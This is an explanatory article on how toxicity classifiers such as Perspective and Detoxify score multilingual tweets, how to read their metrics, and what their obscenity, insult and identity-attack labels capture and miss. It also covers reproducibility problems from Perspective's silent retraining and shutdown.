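# Toxicity classifiers on multilingual social-media text: what obscenity, insult and hate labels capture and miss

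## How a toxicity classifier scores a tweet

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a short text and returns numbers estimating how likely readers are to find it abusive. Platforms use them to sort comments for moderators, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large to read. A typical user is a researcher who has a million tweets in several languages and wants to know how much abuse they contain. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person about 2,800 hours. A classifier takes a small fraction of that time, but it makes errors, and the researcher has to know how large they are before trusting the total.

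Perspective is one of two tools that recur in this work. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free web service. The user sends in a comment and gets scores back. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

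The other tool, Detoxify, is free software that researchers run on their own computers. Hanu and Thewlis built it at the company Unitary, and in their documentation, *Detoxify*, they advise using its multilingual model only on English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian.

Both tools return a score between 0 and 1 for general toxicity and for each of several narrower labels. These include obscenity (swearing and vulgar language), insult (demeaning language aimed at people) and identity attack (hostility towards people because of race, religion, gender or a similar trait).

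### From text to scores

Detoxify's multilingual model is a convenient example. It is built on the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers trained on text in 100 languages. A program called SentencePiece first cuts the tweet into pieces, mostly keeping common words whole and breaking rare or misspelled ones into fragments. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a single list of 250,000 pieces that serves all the languages. The input has no tag identifying its language, which helps with tweets that switch between two.

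Each piece then becomes a list of 768 numbers, which at first depend only on the piece and its position in the tweet. Each of the encoder's 12 layers recalculates every list using information from the other pieces, so "sick" in "sick people need care" ends up with different numbers from "sick" in "that goal was sick". The encoder outputs one list of numbers for the whole tweet.

The last step turns that list into scores. For each label the model has a separate set of weights. It multiplies the numbers by the weights and adds up the results, which gives a total z that can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the sigmoid squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

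score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sigmoid converts a total of 0 to a score of 0.5, a total of 3 to 0.95 and a total of −3 to 0.05. Each label has its own sigmoid, so the scores need not add up to 1, and a friendly tweet can score near zero on every label. For "shut up, you idiot!" Detoxify's original English model returns 0.995 for toxicity, 0.959 for insult and 0.871 for obscenity, but only 0.015 for identity attack and 0.002 for threat.

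This design is easy to break by accident. In *Mismatched results between your lib vs huggingface*, a thread on Unitary's issue tracker, the user pentegroom (2021) asked why the same model gave different scores on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Laura Hanu replied that Hugging Face was applying a softmax, which forces the scores to add up to 1, as if only one label could be correct. Under the softmax, "I will kill you" scored 0.514 for toxicity and 0.458 for threat; with separate sigmoids it scored 0.907 and 0.897. Softmax scores must also add up to 1 when no label fits. "You won't see the sun rise tomorrow" scored 0.607 for toxicity under the softmax and 0.002 with the sigmoid. The low score is a miss, since the sentence is a threat, and Hanu conceded that the models struggle with subtle cases.

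Perspective's newer model, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), differs mainly in the first step. It reads the raw bytes that encode the text instead of using a fixed list of pieces. It considers blocks of one to four bytes around each position and learns during training how much weight to give each block size. A misspelling such as "1diot" therefore reduces its accuracy less. Replacing letters in English comments with look-alike symbols still made the model less accurate, but it outperformed the comparison models at every rate of replacement.

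### How the model learns from human labels

Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder is trained to predict hidden pieces of ordinary, unlabeled text (over two terabytes of it for XLM-RoBERTa). In the process, it learns grammar, word meanings and a good deal of slang.

The second stage, fine-tuning, uses comments that people have labelled. In the Jigsaw data behind Detoxify, up to ten annotators rated each comment on a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and Jigsaw pooled their answers. The model scores a comment, and a formula compares each score s with the human label y, which is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not:

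loss = −[y ln(s) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

If annotators found a comment insulting, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives insult a score of 0.9, and 2.3 when the score is 0.1. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch of comments. Lees and colleagues trained on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English.

The score predicts how annotators would label the tweet. A toxicity score of 0.8 means that roughly eight in ten readers would call the tweet toxic, not that it is twice as nasty as one scoring 0.4. The model can arrive at its prediction in any way, including by relying on individual words. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* gives an example in which "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid".

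### Why English training partly carries over

Most labelled comments are in English, while the researcher's tweets are in other languages. Multilingual classifiers can still score these tweets because the encoder uses the same weights for every language, which tends to give words and sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found this effect even between languages with no vocabulary in common, and attributed it mainly to the shared weights. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) distinguished two parts of multilingual BERT, an older model of the same type: one that aligns the languages and one that makes the prediction regardless of language. If a Turkish insult gets numbers close to those of its English equivalent, weights fitted to English labels will give it a high score too.

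OmniTOX, a classifier in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), keeps its multilingual encoder unchanged, and only a small network on top of it is trained. It is meant to detect toxicity in more than 1,600 languages, including ones absent from the labelled data.

What a model learns from English examples carries over only partly to other languages. Conneau and colleagues measured this on a general task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After training on English examples alone, the smaller XLM-RoBERTa was right 85.8% of the time in English, 79.7% in French and 66.5% in Swahili. One likely reason is that the first stage of training used very different amounts of text for each language, such as 301 gibibytes of English and 0.3 of Hausa. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen,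 2026) reports the same unevenness for toxicity, across scripts and dialects as well as languages.

Abuse is probably harder for a model to recognise across languages than ordinary meaning, because so much of it depends on local swearing. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) revisits an experiment by Debora Nozza on hate against women, in which models trained on one language were tested on tweets in another. In four of the six language pairings, performance fell by more than a quarter compared with training on the target language. Nozza suggests that speakers use some offensive words as mere exclamations, and a model trained on another language mistakes them for attacks on women. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) recommends collecting and labelling some text in the target language.

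The question still applies to newer and larger models. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter model on each of 14 languages in turn and tests it on all 14. According to the paper, the fine-tuned model keeps its knowledge of other languages but becomes specialised in the hate-speech patterns of the language it was trained on.

### Turning scores into counts

To get from scores to a count, the researcher picks a threshold, and every tweet that scores above it gets a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse and also flags more harmless tweets. Checking the result takes a sample that people have labelled by hand. Suppose 1,000 tweets contain 100 toxic ones, and the classifier flags 120 tweets, 80 of them rightly:

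| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are toxic, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of toxic tweets that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless tweets that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

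A researcher who counted flags would report that 12% of the tweets were toxic, but the true share, called the prevalence, is 10%. The estimate is fairly close only because the 40 false flags and the 20 misses partly cancel, and that depends heavily on how common the category is. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had people label random samples of tweets from a single day and found that hate speech made up 0.7% on average. In a million tweets with that prevalence, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate from the table would catch 5,600 of the 7,000 hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 44,000 others. Precision would drop to 11%, and counting flags would give a prevalence of 5%, seven times the true figure.

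### AUC and average precision

Precision, recall and the false-positive rate all change with the threshold. To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers use measures based on how each tool ranks all the tweets by score. The most common is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic tweet scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

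Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. It can be calculated by measuring the precision from the top of the ranking down to each toxic tweet, then averaging those values. Suppose ten tweets include three toxic ones, ranked first, third and sixth. The precisions at those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so average precision is 0.72. AUC compares each toxic tweet with each of the seven harmless ones. The toxic tweet ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, so AUC is 0.81.

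Replacing every harmless tweet with ten copies of itself makes toxicity rarer. The toxic tweet still ranks higher in the same proportion of toxic-harmless pairs, so AUC stays at 0.81. But the toxic tweets now rank 1st, 12th and 33rd, and average precision falls to 0.42. AUC can look good for a rare category because it doesn't account for how many harmless tweets could be falsely flagged.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show how much the two measures can differ on real data. They tested programs that search for a kind of gene, with 111 true cases among some 13,500 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%. The program with the highest AUC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054, while another with an AUC of 0.772 reached 0.106. Both areas are well above chance, since random scores give an area equal to the prevalence, here 0.008.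 An average precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the category was in the test.

The published figures for both toxicity tools, Detoxify and Perspective, are AUCs. Hanu and Thewlis report 0.921 for Detoxify's multilingual model, ranging from 0.892 in Italian to 0.972 in Turkish. Lees and colleagues report an average of 0.919 over 12 languages for the larger of the new Perspective models, ranging from 0.819 in Indonesian to 0.977 in English. Because the test sets differ, these figures don't show which tool is better. They also don't show what share of flags would be correct in a random sample of tweets.

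Tonneau and colleagues chose average precision for their tweets on the ground that it suits rare categories. That is a common view, and McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that as a general rule it is wrong. They rewrite both measures in terms of the false-positive rate, FPR, at thresholds set to the scores of the toxic tweets:

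AUC = 1 − average of FPR

average precision = 1 − (share of harmless tweets) × average of (FPR ÷ share of all tweets flagged)

The two metrics differ because the second line divides by the share of tweets flagged. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers average precision a lot, while AUC penalizes a false positive equally anywhere in the ranking. By this argument, the choice of metric depends on how people will use the scores. Someone who will inspect only the highest-scoring tweets should prefer average precision. AUC is the better choice when misses are the worse error, because mistakes further down the ranking then matter more, however rare the category.

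They also warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour the group with more positives. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Choosing by precision-recall area improved the ranking within the first group but could worsen it within the second, while choosing by AUC improved both. In *HateDay*, 1.0% of the German tweets and 0.3% of the Indonesian ones were hateful, a smaller gap than in the simulation. A researcher who pools the two and picks the tool with the highest average precision may be picking the one that ranks German tweets best.

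## What the obscenity, insult and hate labels capture and miss

Precision, recall and AUC all measure how closely a classifier reproduces human labels. A classifier can do well on all three and still not measure what a researcher wants to measure, because a label's name is a poor guide to what annotators include under it. For example, a researcher who counts toxicity flags to estimate how much hatred a set of tweets contains will also count a lot of friendly swearing.

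### What each label means

Perspective and Detoxify share most of their labels because both were trained on comments that Jigsaw paid people to annotate. Where Detoxify has two names for a label, the first is from its original model.

| Label | Name in Perspective | Name in Detoxify | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | toxicity | toxic / toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion |
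| Severe toxicity | severe toxicity | severe toxic / severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to make someone leave |
| Obscenity | profanity | obscene | Swearing and vulgar language |
| Insult | insult | insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative towards a person or a group |
| Identity attack | identity attack | identity hate / identity attack | Negative or hateful towards someone because of their identity |
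| Threat | threat | threat | Threatening language |
| Sexually explicit | sexually explicit | sexual explicit (not in the original model) | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content |

The wording for insult and identity attack is Jigsaw's, as reproduced in *perspective package*, the manual for a program that connects to the service. The wording for sexually explicit text comes from a parallel Google product, described in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*.

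The one-sentence definitions leave the boundaries between labels unclear. "Immigrants are lazy" is negative about a group, which makes it an insult, and it targets people for their origin, which makes it an identity attack, but it is unclear whether annotators should tick both. According to *A Survey of Toxic Comment Classification Methods* (2021), Jigsaw had released no official definitions for the six labels of Detoxify's original model. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They similarly object that Jigsaw does not explain how the service's labels differ from one another, how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete.

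Detoxify's multilingual model returns the narrower labels as well as toxicity, but its developers evaluated it only on toxicity, because the competition that supplied the test data did the same. Its AUC of 0.921 therefore does not measure how well it finds insults in Turkish or identity attacks in Russian.

### How far the labels overlap

Detoxify's original model was trained on data from a 2018 machine-learning competition on Kaggle. The data set consists of comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. A comment has a label if a majority of its annotators assigned it, according to TensorFlow's documentation. The data set is still in use, and *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) tests a new method on it.

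Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) gives the number of comments with each label, for training and test data together:

| Label | Comments | Share of all 223,549 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| Insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
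| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% |

Obscenity and insult are about equally common, and identity hate is less than a fifth as common as either. The same comment often has more than one label. The column adds up to 49,596 labels, but about 90% of comments have none, so those with any label have an average of 2.2.

The best figures on how particular pairs of labels overlap come from a different collection, the roughly 9,900 comments analysed in *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022). Three quarters of these comments were toxic. Of the obscene comments, 95% were also insults, and 67% of the insults were also obscene. The percentages would differ for ordinary tweets, because this collection is about one set of groups and is far more hostile than typical posts on a platform. Still, a researcher who finds that obscenity and insult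 both rose after an election should suspect that the same tweets produced both findings.

In the same collection, only 48% of the comments that annotators considered identity attacks were also labeled insults, and 32% were also labeled obscene. Using either label alone as a stand-in for hate would have missed more than half of the identity attacks.

A rare label is also harder to learn, because there are few examples to train on. In 2018, Saeed, Shahzad and Kamiran trained five neural networks on the Kaggle comments for *Overlapping Toxic Sentiment Classification using Deep Neural Architectures*. The best network found 71% of the obscene test comments, 58% of the insults and 48% of the identity hate. The weakest never predicted identity hate. Today's classifiers use newer language models and do better, but the shortage of examples is the same.

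### The question that annotators answered

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, looked up the instructions that Jigsaw gave its paid annotators, which described a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Under this wording, a comment needs to meet only one of the two criteria.

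An annotator may find the tweet "fuck yeah, we won" rude but doubt that anyone would leave the discussion over it. The tweet is then toxic under the annotation instructions but not under the public definition. The instructions would also count a graphic description of an injury as toxic, because it could drive readers away without being rude to anybody. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the model then learns from labels that do not match the definition its users read.

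It is unclear how much of the data this affects. Detoxify's developers reproduce the rating scheme for their training comments with the stricter wording, in which a toxic comment is a rude one "that is somewhat likely to make you leave". The early description on the website of Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team behind Perspective, uses the looser wording, which covers comments that people called toxic "or likely to make them leave a conversation". Either Jigsaw changed the instructions between data sets or its documents are inconsistent.

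Whichever wording they saw, annotators read each comment without the surrounding conversation and guessed whether it would make a stranger leave the discussion. Some evidence on actual behavior points the other way. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and a Twitter study in which toxic conversations had larger reply trees than others. A high toxicity score is therefore not evidence that a tweet drove anyone away. Google Cloud's "toxic" label covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content and no longer mentions people leaving.

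Annotators also answered five yes-or-no questions about whether each comment was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity. Perspective's narrower labels come from those answers, so they avoid the problem with "or", but they have other problems.

### Obscenity

Obscenity is the most straightforward label. Swear words trigger it, and disguised spellings can too. For example, the best network trained by Saeed and colleagues labeled "shyt man" and "@ss hole" obscene.

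The obscenity label correctly flags "That's a great fucking idea" if the researcher is measuring how much people swear, but treating that flag as a sign of hostility is an error. The general toxicity score can lead to the same error because it rises with swearing, whatever the writer meant. Detoxify's developers warn in their documentation that a comment containing words associated with swearing or insults is likely to be classified as toxic even if it is humorous or self-deprecating.

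Surge AI, a company that sells labelled data, tested how Perspective scores swearing. Its staff collected 500 social-media posts that swore harmlessly ("Fuck dude, nurses are the shit") and 500 that swore abusively. Perspective gave a toxicity score above 0.9 to 87% of the abusive posts and 61% of the harmless ones. If posts were flagged at that threshold, which is much stricter than the usual 0.5, 41% of the flagged posts in this sample would be harmless. Among real tweets, the share depends on how much of the swearing is harmless, and in many parts of the platform most of it probably is.

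One alternative is the severe toxicity score, which Jigsaw trained on the comments that annotators rated "very toxic". According to *perspective package*, it is much less sensitive to positive uses of swear words. However, using it lowers recall. Fewer than one in ten of the toxic Kaggle comments have the severe label, and the best network in the comparison by Saeed and colleagues found only 13% of those that do.

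The obscenity label isn't designed to catch politely phrased hostility, which matters only if the researcher expected it to. The omission is more serious for the toxicity score. An early press critique archived by the AI Incident Database said that Perspective rated profanity as highly toxic but often rated deeply harmful statements as safe, and that people have long used politeness to disguise hateful speech.

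### Insult

The most obvious trigger for the insult label is a demeaning word aimed at someone. The network from Saeed and colleagues labels "you are stupid" as only toxic and insulting. It also labels "Get the f**k out of this room" as an insult, although the sentence demeans nobody in particular. It probably learned this from training comments in which swearing and insults often appeared together.

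Jigsaw's definition of an insult includes any "negative comment towards a person or a group of people", which covers a tweet calling a minister incompetent. Whether that tweet is abuse or fair criticism depends on facts that aren't in the text. Teasing between friends, self-deprecating jokes and complaints that repeat an insult ("he called me an idiot in front of everyone") use the same words as real insults, so they may also be flagged.

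The score also doesn't show whom an insult is aimed at. Perspective's experimental labels come closer. Rieder and Skop describe a set built from 16 million comments moderated by *The New York Times*, with separate scores for attacks on an article's author and attacks on another commenter. But the newspaper's moderators created these tags for their own daily work on its comment section, years before anyone planned to train a model on them, so it is doubtful that the labels suit tweets. Bassey Etim, a former community editor, also told Rieder and Skop that moderators simply tagged most rejected comments "inflammatory".

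The insult label most often misses contempt expressed without insulting words. "How sweet that you have an opinion" is condescending but contains no word that an annotator could call an insult. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) introduces a data set with separate labels for condescension, sarcasm, dismissiveness and unfair generalisations, none of which is among the standard labels of Perspective or Detoxify. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins (2022) built a test from kinds of toxic language that earlier evaluations had overlooked and found that Perspective did badly in several categories.

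Politicians are practised at polite contempt, and their tweets gave Perspective one of its worst results. Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin (2025) compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. As Hartmann and colleagues report, the highest F1 that Perspective reached at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

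F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier gets an F1 of 0.33 if a third of its flags are right and it finds a third of the uncivil tweets. If one in five tweets is uncivil, flagging every tweet gives the same score. The 0.33 is already the best score over all thresholds.

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, ran a classifier over all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that used Perspective's toxicity score for a concept it was not built to measure. The trend could still be real. If the classifier misses the same share of uncivil tweets every year and wrongly flags the same share of civil ones, the level it measures will be wrong but will still rise when incivility rises.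 That assumption fails if politicians changed their style, for instance by swearing more without being ruder. Distinguishing a change in style from a rise in incivility requires hand-labelled tweets from both ends of the period.

In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had people rate the civility of American news and concluded that models like Perspective are also inadequate for analysing news.

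### Identity attack and the weight of identity words

Researchers who want to measure hate speech usually use the identity attack label. It is the closest match, but the model has to distinguish hostility towards a group from mentions of the group's name, and its training data makes that difficult. People who abuse Muslims or gay men tend to name them, so in the comments that Jigsaw collected, those names appeared mostly in abuse. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes an audit of Perspective's training data, which found that annotators had labelled most comments containing identity terms as toxic. The model learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity, and it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

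Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw described that failure in 2018 and proposed a remedy. As Rieder and Skop explain, they listed 51 common identity terms and built test sentences from templates, swapping one term for another to see which raised the score. They then added Wikipedia articles containing the terms to the training data as examples of harmless text, until texts containing each term were no more likely to be toxic than texts in the data set as a whole. The method worked well for the 51 terms but made no such correction for names of groups that weren't on the list.

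A second data set, made of comments from news sites, has a related imbalance. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 8% of all comments in the data set are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men. Jigsaw had annotators record which identities the comments mentioned, and in 2019 it held a competition for models less biased by these mentions. Detoxify's "unbiased" model comes from that competition.

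Its original model does not. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that the tweet "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" gets a toxicity score of 0.68, which rises to 0.90 when "Muslim" replaces "Christian". Both versions report a crime without attacking a religion, but a researcher using a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the one with "Muslim".

Inverting the sigmoid converts the scores of 0.68 and 0.90 to total z values of about 0.76 and 2.19, so changing one word added about 1.4. If the same change added as much to a bland sentence scoring 0.05, the new score would be 0.18, still far below any common threshold. The word matters most in sentences that are already near the threshold, such as news about violence. This is a single pair that Ghimire chose for a teaching tool, so it can't establish how often such flips happen among real tweets.

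### HateCheck's paired sentences

Measuring these errors properly requires many sentence pairs. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a test suite of 3,728 short English sentences, written after interviews with 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen of its tests use hateful sentences and 11 use harmless ones. Each harmless sentence is a close copy of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Some pairs share a slur, as in the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights". Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

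HateCheck tested four models in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT trained for the study, one on tweets labelled by Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets labelled by Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial products, Perspective (using its identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5) and the moderation service SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model classified correctly.

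| Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise for a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
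| Negated hate ("No ... deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Abuse of an individual | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of other groups, such as artists | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences are weak evidence that it can recognize them, because it labeled almost everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful sentences. Its mistake of flagging reclaimed slurs is more striking because it flagged so little else.

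All four models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but got most of the reclaimed slurs wrong. Perspective misclassified all 51 sentences that used the n-word or either of two slurs for gay men in a friendly way. It flagged 72% of the reclaimed slurs overall but only 66% of the slurs in hateful sentences. The two tests use different mixes of slurs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that the model could distinguish friendly use from hostile use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites similar errors on other in-group speech, in African American English and in the tweets of drag queens.

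The near-perfect scores for harmless swearing are consistent with the warning in Detoxify's documentation and with Surge AI's test of Perspective, because HateCheck tests for hate and the other two concern toxicity. Annotators may well call "what a fucking day" rude, but they will not say it attacks someone's identity. The Kaggle data contains 12,140 obscene comments and 2,117 with identity hate, so even if every hateful comment were also obscene, more than 80% of the obscene ones would not be hateful. A model trained on such data learns that swearing alone does not make a comment hateful. The BERT models had the same advantage, because Röttger and colleagues counted merely offensive tweets as non-hateful in training.

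Friendly uses of slurs are much rarer in training data, and Sabadin and colleagues think this is why the models failed on them. Switching from toxicity to identity attack removes most of the errors caused by swearing but does not reduce the errors caused by slurs.

The label is also less selective than its definition implies. Perspective flagged 37% of the sentences abusing groups such as artists or capitalists. These sentences are insults, but HateCheck's definition of hate speech excludes them. A tweet that is offensive but not hateful can therefore score higher than a hateful one, even on this label.

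HateCheck has limits, which its makers acknowledge. Passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness, and because the sentences were written for testing, the percentages can't be converted into error rates for real tweets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out the most telling test, on reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

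### Quoted hate and coded hate

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes "they are scum" uses the phrase, while someone who writes "stop calling them scum" mentions it and means roughly the opposite. Perspective's identity attack score correctly classified only 16% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and 18% of those that referred to it without quotation marks. One HateCheck interviewee had seen this in practice, with the system flagging users who quoted someone to call that person out.

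After a racist attack, many people post to condemn it, often repeating the attacker's words. A classifier that can't distinguish quoting hateful words from using them will label many of these posts as hateful, so the count of hateful tweets will surge when opposition to hate is surging. A researcher looking only at averages could not notice the error, but reading a few dozen of the flagged tweets would quickly reveal it.

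Classifiers can also miss hate that avoids the expected words. Stereotypes may be phrased as compliments or concern, and antisemitic writers often replace "Jews" with words such as "globalists" that only some readers decode. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech and detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Perspective did better on HateCheck, catching 85% of the sentences that derogate a group indirectly, such as by saying that its members "belong in a zoo". But those sentences name the group, which gives the model an identity word to go on that coded hate lacks. HateCheck also leaves out humour, because the people Röttger and colleagues interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful.

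Newer systems make fewer of these errors but have not eliminated them. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a word list to two recent guard models (language models trained to sort text by a written safety policy). Each system had to rank hateful sentences above harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

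### Which label for which question

Hartmann and colleagues found that studies use Perspective in three ways. Some use the toxicity score to measure toxic language, which is what Jigsaw built it for. Others use the identity attack score to measure hate speech, and usually acknowledge that the two differ. The worst practice, in their view, is to ask about hate speech or political incivility but measure toxicity without mentioning the difference. Researchers can avoid this by writing down their question before choosing a score.

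| Research question | Label | Main errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| How much do people swear? | Obscenity | Misses unusual swear words; says nothing about hostility |
| How much language would readers find rude? | Toxicity | Counts friendly swearing; identity words push scores up |
| How often do people demean others? | Insult | Counts teasing, quoted insults and some fair criticism; misses sarcasm and condescension |
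| How much hate speech is there? | Identity attack, as a stand-in | Counts reclaimed slurs and quoted hate; misses coded hate |
| How often do people threaten others? | Threat | Very few training examples; misses veiled threats |
| Who is the target of the abuse? | None | Scores do not identify a target |
| How uncivil are politicians? | None | Toxicity agrees poorly with human judgements of incivility |
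| How common are polite contempt and dismissiveness? | None | The standard labels do not include them |
| How common are stereotypes and coded antisemitism? | None | Identity attack catches mainly the explicit cases |
| Does abuse drive people out of discussions? | None | Requires data on who stopped posting |

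## Choosing a classifier whose results can be repeated

For most of the past decade, researchers usually chose Perspective, which shuts down on December 31, 2026. Its developer, Jigsaw, stopped accepting requests for access in February. The closure notice names no successor and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a standalone tool of this kind. Discourse, which makes forum software and used to offer a Perspective plugin, now sends its users to a plugin built on general language models.

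To check a count of toxic tweets, someone else has to run the same model on the same tweets and get the same scores. Because Perspective is closing, nobody will be able to do that from January for a study that used it. This was often impossible already, because Jigsaw kept changing the model without announcing it.

### A decade of reliance on Perspective

Many kinds of research relied on Perspective. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested it alongside other systems, usually as a baseline for a new classifier. Another 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

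Perspective was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and needed no preparation of the text. Researchers who wanted their results to be comparable with earlier ones also had reason to choose it because earlier studies had used it, and that reason grew stronger with each new study that did the same.

This reliance had drawbacks. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure such gaps but not trace their cause, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. An ordinary tweet fits within that limit, but a long post from a paying user may not.

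A less obvious problem was circular testing. Some researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores, then used Perspective again to evaluate them. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, a classifier trained this way learns the same mistake, and the test scores it as correct. Anyone considering a replacement should therefore check that its published accuracy was measured against human labels.

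Hartmann and colleagues argue for a publicly governed replacement for Perspective, so they concentrate on what went wrong with it. They acknowledge that its faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

### Silent retraining

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model to test whether it continues them with toxic text. The dataset's creators scored the text with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

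The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, although these counts give 46%. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

Suppose a researcher scored a sample of tweets in 2020 and a fresh sample in 2023. If retraining affected tweets as much as it affected these prompts, toxicity would seem to have fallen by almost half even if people were as rude as before. The effect on real tweets was probably different, because the collection has equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale and so contains far more borderline text than ordinary tweets do.

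This method of selection could also explain part of the fall in the top quarter of the scale, from 25,000 sentences to 5,228, because sentences chosen for very high scores under one model tend to score lower under any other. But the same effect should have pushed the lowest-scoring sentences up, and the bottom quarter grew from 25,000 to 48,600, so the newer model gave lower scores overall.

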